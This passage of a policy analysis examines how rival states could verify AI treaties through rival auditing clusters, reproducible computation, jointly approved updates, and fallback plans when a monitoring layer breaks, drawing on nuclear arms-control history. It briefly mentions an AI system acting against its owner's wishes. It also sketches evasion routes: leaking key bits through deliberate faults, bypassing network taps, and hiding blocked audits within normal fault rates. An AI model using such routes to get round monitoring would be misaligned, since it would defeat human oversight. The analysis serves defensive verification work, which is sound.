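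Nobody has built the complete system. The gateway exists as a Python simulation that ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* states that the design still needs empirical validation and attacks by specialist red teams. The auditing environment with three rival clusters exists only as a specification. The most similar project is TrustGuard, an academic design in which a small device re-checks a processor's arithmetic before releasing any output. The device's prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, but it relied on one trusted checker instead of several rival ones.

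### Unanimity, majority and referees

Cankaya's design requires all the clusters to agree before a result can leave. A majority rule would tolerate a faulty cluster but also make cheating easier. To compare the rules, suppose for illustration that each of three clusters has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt and a 1 percent chance of malfunctioning during an audit.

Under unanimity, a false result requires all three clusters to be corrupt, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. Under majority, any two are enough, and the probability is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. Unanimity is more vulnerable to malfunctions, because a single one blocks an honest result. This happens in 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent, of audits. Under majority, it takes two malfunctions to block an honest result, which happens in only 0.03 percent of audits.

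*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) mentions another option, replicated execution with refereed disputes, which needs only one honest participant among several. Computers that disagree compare their intermediate results to find the first step at which they differ, and a referee recalculates that step. Each comparison halves the range, so they can find one step among a billion in about 30 comparisons. The step may be simple enough for a very basic processor to check, so the two sides might be able to agree on a referee.

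The next table compares the three rules. Its third column assumes that the Prover is cheating and therefore controls its own cluster.

| Rule | False result passes, all clusters 10% likely to be corrupt | False result passes, Prover's cluster certainly corrupt | Honest result blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 19% | 0.03% |
| Referee that never errs | 0.1% | 1% | 0.0001% |

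The third column applies to a Verifier facing a cheater, and majority voting looks much worse there. The Prover needs to corrupt only one of the other two clusters. If it secretly controls the third party, much as the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, it has a majority. Under unanimity, the Verifier's own cluster can still block the false result. The Prover also has reason to prefer unanimity, because under majority voting the Verifier and a corrupt third party could together release the Prover's secrets.

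The drawback of requiring unanimity is that any party can block a result. In an environment that runs 1,000 audits a day, accidental malfunctions would block about 30 results a day under unanimity and about one every three days under majority. A Prover that blocked five true findings a day could hide them in the normal daily variation. Over a month, 150 blocks beyond the usual 890 or so would be very unlikely to occur by chance, but the parties would notice only if they had measured the normal fault rate beforehand. A referee could settle disputes about arithmetic, but not about whether a particular use of AI was forbidden.

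Blocked results can also leak secrets. The Verifier's cluster has had access to the Prover's data, and it can send one bit out each time it deliberately disagrees with a correct verdict. At ten such faults a day, it could send a 256-bit encryption key in 26 days. *A system overview* therefore has the parties agree on a maximum fault rate and treat any faults above it as suspicious.

Agreement also means little if all the clusters use the same AI model to screen for forbidden uses, since they would share its mistakes. Two commenters on the draft raised the related problem of false alarms. If AI inspectors often flag innocent work, a cheater can wait for the Verifier to get used to dismissing alarms instead of trying to avoid setting them off. One of the commenters added that the false-alarm rate is a property of the detector, so diplomats cannot remove it by negotiating a better procedure.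 Cankaya's published replies do not address this objection.

### Making different computers agree exactly

The clusters need different hardware so that they do not share vulnerabilities, but different hardware may round numbers differently, for example because it adds them in another order. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested software that converts text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results, but results from x86 and ARM, the two main families of processor, differed by up to 0.00000019 in one test. Even a difference that small produces a completely different hash, so honest clusters could constantly disagree.

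A commenter on *A system overview* said that exact re-running demands much more than the draft implied. It requires every part of the software to behave predictably, including code that chip vendors keep secret, and any update can break it. The commenter expected this to slow most work, honest or not, and push it to unmonitored data centres.

Cankaya replied that models already normally give reproducible results when they answer questions. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya ran unmodified AI software repeatedly on NVIDIA chips and got results identical to the last bit as long as the chip model, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. The exceptions came from code in which parallel processes add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

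The Verifier can repeat such a calculation without the Prover's type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. For one type of component in a small language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values compared. Checking 3,200 randomly chosen answers a day from a much larger model would take about three high-end processors, or perhaps 30 with the extra work of imitating the chips.

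The commenter accepted this for answering questions but not for training, which Cankaya had not tested. Training software often adds numbers in no fixed order, but the Chinese company DeepSeek already trains with alternatives, so the obstacle may be smaller than the commenter feared. Software updates are still a burden, because the models' internal values differed by 1 to 5 percent when Cankaya compared two versions of NVIDIA's software. Auditors would therefore have to know and reproduce the exact version behind each record.

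Integer arithmetic avoids the rounding problem because adding whole numbers in a different order gives the same total. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on ordinary processors and graphics chips. The paper compares its speed only with its own slow reference version, so it does not show how much speed a Prover would lose by switching from its usual software.

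Requiring exact agreement can introduce a shared cause of failure. If all three clusters used the same program to imitate NVIDIA chips, a flaw in that program could make them all accept the same false record. Each party should therefore write its own version from a common description of how the chips round numbers, although errors in that description would still affect everyone.

### Experience with nuclear warheads

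Arms control experts have worked for decades on equipment that two rivals must both trust. An information barrier, such as the prototype that Kütt and Glaser built around an old processor, analyses a warhead's secret radiation measurements and displays only a simple result. The host country has to be sure that the device reveals nothing else (certification), and the inspectors have to be sure that the result is genuine (authentication).

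Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, because the last side to examine it could alter it. To resolve this conflict, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose that the two sides design the device together and the host certify several identical copies. The inspectors then pick one copy at random to use and at least one more to take home for a thorough examination. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares and test the copy chosen for use together before using it.

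Suppose the host prepares ten copies, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and another to take home. The host does best by altering five. This gives it a 28 percent chance that the inspectors use an altered copy and take home a clean one, but a 50 percent chance that they take home an altered one and discover the fraud. If the inspectors take three home, the host does best by altering two, which succeeds 13 percent of the time and leads to discovery 53 percent of the time. These figures assume that the home laboratory can find the alteration.

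The procedure has had little testing. According to MacArthur and colleagues, earlier projects had only partly demonstrated joint development, and how to carry out random selection in practice was not well understood. Testing on site is also hard, because inspectors can't easily put a known radioactive source into the device without the host knowing which source it is. The proposal assumes that both sides want the agreement to work, but a Verifier of AI must prepare for a Prover that does not.

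Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007 and practised inspections between two invented countries. In the 2010 exercise, they compromised: the host supplied and operated the equipment but accepted random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to a UK government presentation (2012). The British programme's general rule is that both host and inspectors must approve all verification equipment, according to another UK government document.

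Britain and Norway also swapped roles between exercises. MacArthur and colleagues expect this to restrain a host, because the host knows it will be the inspector on the next visit. The United States and China would be in the same position, since each would be the Prover at home and the Verifier abroad.

Arms control is a less encouraging precedent for the technology. Cankaya points out that after three decades, arms control researchers have not produced mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple chips. AI auditing needs far more computing than an information barrier, so Cankaya's design compares separate computers instead of asking both sides to trust one. Rivals have hardly begun to design such systems together. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 participants at an early workshop found no real community in mainland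 China working on verification for AI treaties. Chinese and Western researchers have since written together about verification, but they are still far from building shared hardware.

### Approving updates together

Rivals can also divide control over software. In the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) proposals, a guarantee processor beside each AI chip would enforce rules that the parties could change after installation. No government would want its chips restricted by rules that a rival could rewrite alone, so the processor would accept an update only if several parties had signed it.

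As with a divided signing key, requiring more signatures makes it harder to force through a harmful update but easier to block a repair. If an update needs k signatures out of n, k parties can force through a harmful update and n − k + 1 can block a useful one. With five signatories and a threshold of four, for example, any two parties can block a repair. An agreement could set a lower threshold for suspending a faulty feature than for changing the rules, provided that a suspension could not disable the checks.

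Several signatures add little if all the signatories rely on the same review. Each signatory should compile the published source code independently and confirm that the result has the same hash as the proposed update. Otherwise, one corrupted compiler could insert a backdoor that everyone then signs. This method does not work for code that vendors keep secret. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a proposal for confidential safety audits, accepts that users must trust AMD or Intel for the lowest levels of a processor's software because outsiders cannot rebuild them.

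### What rivals may still share

*Double Blind Evals* argues that this secret code is the same for every customer, so the operator of a server cannot use it to target a particular victim. That is reassuring for a customer worried about its cloud provider, but it also means that two rivals' separately owned computers have the same flaws if they use the same processor. Rivals that buy from the same foundry also risk trojans in both sides' devices. The United States and China could each make simple monitors at home, but their clusters might still contain the same commercial parts.

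All the parties also rely on the same walls and cables. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, the approach critically depends on the Prover being unable to bypass the taps. If the Prover smuggles data out by radio or over a power line, three honest clusters will check the same incomplete records and all report no problem. Splitters are easy to inspect, but someone has to guard them afterwards, preferably a team drawn from rival states.

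A hidden data centre would escape every device in the scheme. One commenter on *A system overview* argued that the design therefore needs chip tracking that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but left it outside the design, describing the solutions as more political than technical.

A third state might hack both rivals, and their hostility to each other would not protect against this. Under a unanimity rule, it would have to compromise every cluster to pass a false result, but only one to disrupt the agreement. By making that cluster disagree at random, it could block audits and lead each rival to suspect the other. Another commenter noted that Cankaya considers only human opponents. The threat of exposure might not deter an AI system acting against its owner's wishes.

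Smaller states have a harder choice because most cannot make their own chips. Such a state could obtain one American and one Chinese computer and accept a result only when both agree. But when it checks a Chinese data centre, the Chinese computer does not protect it against a false result, so it has to trust the American one. If the two disagree, the state has to decide which government to believe.

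Collusion also looks more plausible to a smaller state. The two leading powers might both want to exceed a limit that protects everyone else, and each could overlook the other's violations. A group of smaller states could make this harder by designing a simple monitor together, having it made at an older foundry outside both powers' control, and insisting that it be installed in both powers' data centres.

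## Keeping an agreement working after a layer is found broken

Graceful degradation means that a verification scheme keeps operating with less assurance after part of it fails, following a plan made in advance. For instance, the parties might accept tighter limits and more inspections while engineers replace a faulty network tap. Without a plan, they would have to choose during a crisis between relying on a damaged scheme and abandoning the agreement.

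Finding a broken layer is different from detecting a violation. If researchers discover that the Prover could have forged its chips' reports, the Verifier loses evidence of compliance but gains no evidence of cheating. The IAEA's Board of Governors made this distinction in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In one paragraph of its resolution, the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material were non-compliance. In another, it found only that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no material. An AI agreement could provide for both findings, since a violation calls for penalties and a broken layer for repairs.

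### What one broken layer reveals about the others

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a shared cause, such as a sabotaged foundry, has broken every layer. Otherwise, each layer has an independent 5 percent chance of being broken. If the Verifier discovers that the network taps are broken, the probability of the shared cause rises from 1 percent to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

Once the taps are found broken, the chance that chip attestation is also broken rises from 6 to 21 percent, and the chance that attestation and the power sensors are both broken rises from about 1 to 17 percent. Both of these layers become less trustworthy just when the parties are likely to rely on them more.

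The Verifier should therefore examine the other layers first. If the sensors are also broken, the probability of the shared cause rises to 80 percent. It falls to 4 percent if an examination that detects 80 percent of faults finds nothing wrong with the sensors. An examination that cannot detect the shared cause, such as an ordinary functional test when the cause is a trojan, would leave the probability at about 17 percent.

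Finding out why the taps failed can change these figures more than anything else. If engineers trace the fault to a program that only the taps use, the shared cause becomes unlikely again. If they trace it to a cryptographic library, the dependency map will show which other devices contain it. The Verifier should keep the broken devices, because a Prover that replaced them quickly could destroy the best evidence of the cause.

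### Re-checking old evidence

The Verifier also has to work out when the layer first failed, because everything the layer has reported since then is in doubt. It can then obtain some of the original data from the Prover, compare them with the hashes it received earlier and repeat the checks on sound equipment, unless the broken device recorded the hashes.

This works only if the Prover still has the data. To protect private and secret information, Baker and colleagues suggest a short storage period, perhaps days, especially when no discrepancies have appeared. If someone discovered a flaw a year later, almost nothing would be left to re-check. Privacy and secrecy are bigger obstacles to longer storage than cost. By their figures, storing usage data for a month costs about 0.02 percent as much as processing it with a large AI model, so a year would cost about 0.2 percent. One compromise would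 be to delete most data quickly but keep an encrypted sample, chosen at random from the hashes, on the Prover's territory for several years.

A Prover might still claim to have lost the sample. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a failure to cooperate as a procedural violation, so the Verifier would not have to prove what the missing records contained.

### The incentive to hide a flaw

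Even an honest Prover may want to conceal a flaw if disclosure is expensive. Suppose reporting one leads to a month-long shutdown of 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental price that Baker and colleagues use, the shutdown costs about $144 million. If the Verifier has a 20 percent chance of later discovering the concealment, the penalty has to exceed $720 million for disclosure to be cheaper. If disclosure led only to extra inspections and restrictions that cost a tenth as much, a penalty of about $72 million would be enough. An agreement should therefore treat a party that promptly reports a flaw more leniently than one that waits for someone else to find it.

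This does little to influence a Prover that wants to cheat, since the flaw may be worth far more to it than any penalty. The duty to disclose still helps in that case, because it gives employees a clear rule whose violation they can report. They would need protection for reporting flaws as well as violations.

The Verifier also has reasons not to report a flaw in a monitoring device. Its intelligence agencies might use the flaw to spy on the data centre, or leave it open to see whether the Prover exploits it. The duty to report flaws should therefore apply to both sides. Reports should go to a confidential technical body first, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would show potential cheaters how to exploit it.

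### Escalation steps

Baker and colleagues list five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings, such as a test anomaly that may have an innocent explanation. Most can be adapted to broken layers, though that was not their original purpose. The right-hand column below shows one way to do this.

| Step | Response to an ambiguous finding | Response to a broken layer |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Ask the Prover to explain | Ask the Prover and suppliers when the flaw appeared and which devices have it |
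| Focused investigation | Check the suspicious site or activity more intensively | Examine the other layers for the same cause |
| More intrusive verification | Let tests reveal more, or let people inspect the Prover's declarations | Replace the lost layer with a substitute agreed beforehand |
| Precautionary pause | Turn off some or all AI clusters | Turn off clusters that the remaining layers cannot cover |
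| Partial penalty | Deter the Prover from combining many ambiguous violations | Punish only if the Prover caused or concealed the flaw |

Some of the original responses would not work if a layer is broken. For example, more random sampling does not help if the Prover can bypass the recording device.

The parties should name the substitutes in advance, when neither knows which side will need them. If taps are broken, the substitutes might be resident inspectors and spare taps of a different design. More intrusive checks are harder to negotiate during a crisis because of what they expose. Baker and colleagues would begin with the Prover's own employees, who may already have access to the declarations. The last resort is for the Verifier to read the Prover's code directly, which gives up confidentiality.

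### Halting or continuing

How long the parties can safely wait depends on how quickly someone could complete a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach this limit. At the same efficiency, 1,000 chips would take 12 days and 100,000 chips about three hours. A large data centre could therefore exceed the limit before diplomats could arrange a meeting. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, 100,000 chips would need almost four months, which might be long enough to install new taps.

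If the limit is strict and data centres are large, a pause may have to come before any request for clarification. A pause would also interrupt services that people depend on, and it would be hard to sustain through a long repair. The draft allows a less drastic option, restricting the bandwidth between chips. Training needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model, at least with the methods of 2025, so operators with slow cables could keep serving customers but could not train large models efficiently. Inspectors can check cables without relying on the broken layer, although new training methods that need less bandwidth would weaken this safeguard.

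The parties could also suspend a rule that they can no longer check and keep the rest. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar choice by the United States and the Soviet Union when they negotiated a nuclear test ban in 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which continued for decades. Suspending a rule on AI might likewise save an agreement but permit the activity that most worried the parties.

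### Iran's nuclear programme since 2021

The IAEA uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record, kept with cameras, seals and inspections, of what has happened to nuclear material or equipment. If there is a gap in the record for some material, inspectors can often measure the material again. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA does this in response to some ambiguous findings, although remeasuring is slow and costly.

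In February 2021, Iran stopped allowing much of the monitoring that it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's cameras kept running but Iran held the recordings. According to the conflict research organisation Crisis Group, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi later warned that repeatedly extending this arrangement was making it harder to restore continuity of knowledge. The IAEA still had not received the recordings when Iran removed the equipment in June 2022. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency will never be able to restore continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges.

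Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium there until Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attacks nine days later. The IAEA stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but in November 2026 they still had no access to it, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

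Satellite images have been a poor replacement for inspections. They showed bomb damage and vehicles near a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but could not show whether the uranium was still inside. The IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran announced the day before the attacks. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme. Iran complained to the IAEA about the offer and stressed the need for confidentiality, so trying to get information from people may have made it harder to bring inspectors back.

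The cameras, declarations and inspections used different equipment and staff, but all of them needed Iran's consent. Satellite monitoring continued because it did not need that consent. The June 2025 strikes also ended inspections that Iran had still been allowing. Strikes could do the same under the MIRI draft, which permits them as a last resort and cites those of June 2025 as a precedent.

Iran argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime (Rauf, 2025, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the IAEA Board, says that no circumstances permit a suspension. Neither position provides a procedure for partial inspections. Iran and the IAEA agreed on one in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared it terminated that November. A year later, four Western governments were still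 demanding access to the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, believes inspectors could still rebuild much of the uranium record. They have data from shortly before the attacks, including a count of tagged storage cylinders that they could compare with what remains. AI inspectors could recount chips in the same way, and the MIRI draft would help by requiring each state to update a register of its large chip clusters at least every 90 days. But a recount cannot show whether the Prover trained a forbidden model during the gap.

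### Consultative commissions and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union created a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle disputes under their first agreements on nuclear arms. Its tasks included reviewing ambiguous situations and unintended interference with satellites and other national means of verification. In the 1970s, Moscow complained that shelters over American missile silos were hiding the silos from its satellites. After discussions in the commission, the United States made the shelters smaller, which restored some of the lost visibility without either side having to prove a violation.

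The commission was less effective when one side would not give way. The United States challenged a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but the Soviet government did not admit until 1989 that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Later treaties had similar bodies. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a coordinating group for AI incidents, with consultation and review afterwards. Such a group could discuss a broken layer, but someone would still need the authority to order a remedy.

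New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, shows what can happen when a party also stops using the commission. The treaty took effect in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and postponed a commission meeting planned for that November. In February 2023, it suspended its participation but promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding most of its own data.

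Satellites and other intelligence replaced the inspections. They could count silos and submarines but could not reliably count the warheads on each missile. The US State Department judged that Russia did not significantly exceed the limits in 2023, although it might have gone slightly over the warhead cap for part of the year. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension, so it didn't specify which checks should continue or what should replace the others.

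### Snapback and the power of the default

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure, called snapback, for restoring UN sanctions. Any of the deal's other parties could report significant non-performance to the Security Council. Sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions a month later, although Iran, Russia and China disputed that this was legal.

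Snapback got around a veto but did not repair verification. Rauf reports that it led Iran to suspend cooperation with the IAEA except at two reactors. Snapback may work better for a broken layer if it automatically brings back a protective measure instead of a punishment. For example, slower links between chips could take effect after a fixed number of days unless both sides agreed that the repair was adequate.

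The MIRI draft also has a 30-day period, but with the opposite default. The head of its technical body can immediately tighten the limits on training, unmonitored chip clusters and research when waiting would create a security risk. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves them. A Prover on the council could therefore wait for the tighter limits to expire.

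### What the MIRI draft covers

The draft contains a strong response to failed verification. If the technical body judges that its methods cannot give sufficient assurance, owners must power off their AI hardware, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms must confirm that it stays off. Factories that cannot feasibly be monitored must also stop producing chips. The draft also mentions chips that the council could disable remotely, but remote disabling may not work if the chips' security features have failed.

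Its articles cover some of the other useful provisions only partly, and the rest not at all:

| Provision | What the draft contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of flaws | A duty to report large training runs | A duty to report flaws in verification equipment |
| Protection for people who report | Protection and asylum for those who report violations | Clear cover for reporting a flaw that nobody has exploited |
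| Substitute measures | Six kinds of verification method, which the technical body can update | A named substitute for each method |
| Tighter limits until repair | Emergency changes for 30 days | A way to keep them if one council member objects |
| Re-checking stored evidence | Re-running of declared work | A storage period and a duty to re-check after a failure |
| Deadlines | A reply within 36 hours and an explanation within five days | A deadline for repairs |
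| Deciding body | A technical body under the Executive Council | Protection against a veto by the Prover |

Scher and colleagues have left some annexes for later, and these could supply many of the missing details, but the articles themselves have other problems. The draft restricts research that would undermine verification, which could be read to include looking for flaws in a monitoring device. Explicitly exempting authorised security testing would avoid this. Inspections of suspected sites need the agreement of every council member and are limited to 20 a year in each country, but a Verifier might need many more after a widespread failure.

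The veto is the most serious gap, because any council member can overrule the technical body. A state whose own chips were no longer verifiable might block the order to power them off. The parties could instead let such an order stand until every council member agreed to lift it, but then a state could report a made-up flaw to shut down its rival's data centres. Requiring the state to demonstrate the flaw on a spare device would make this harder, but might teach a cheater how to exploit it.
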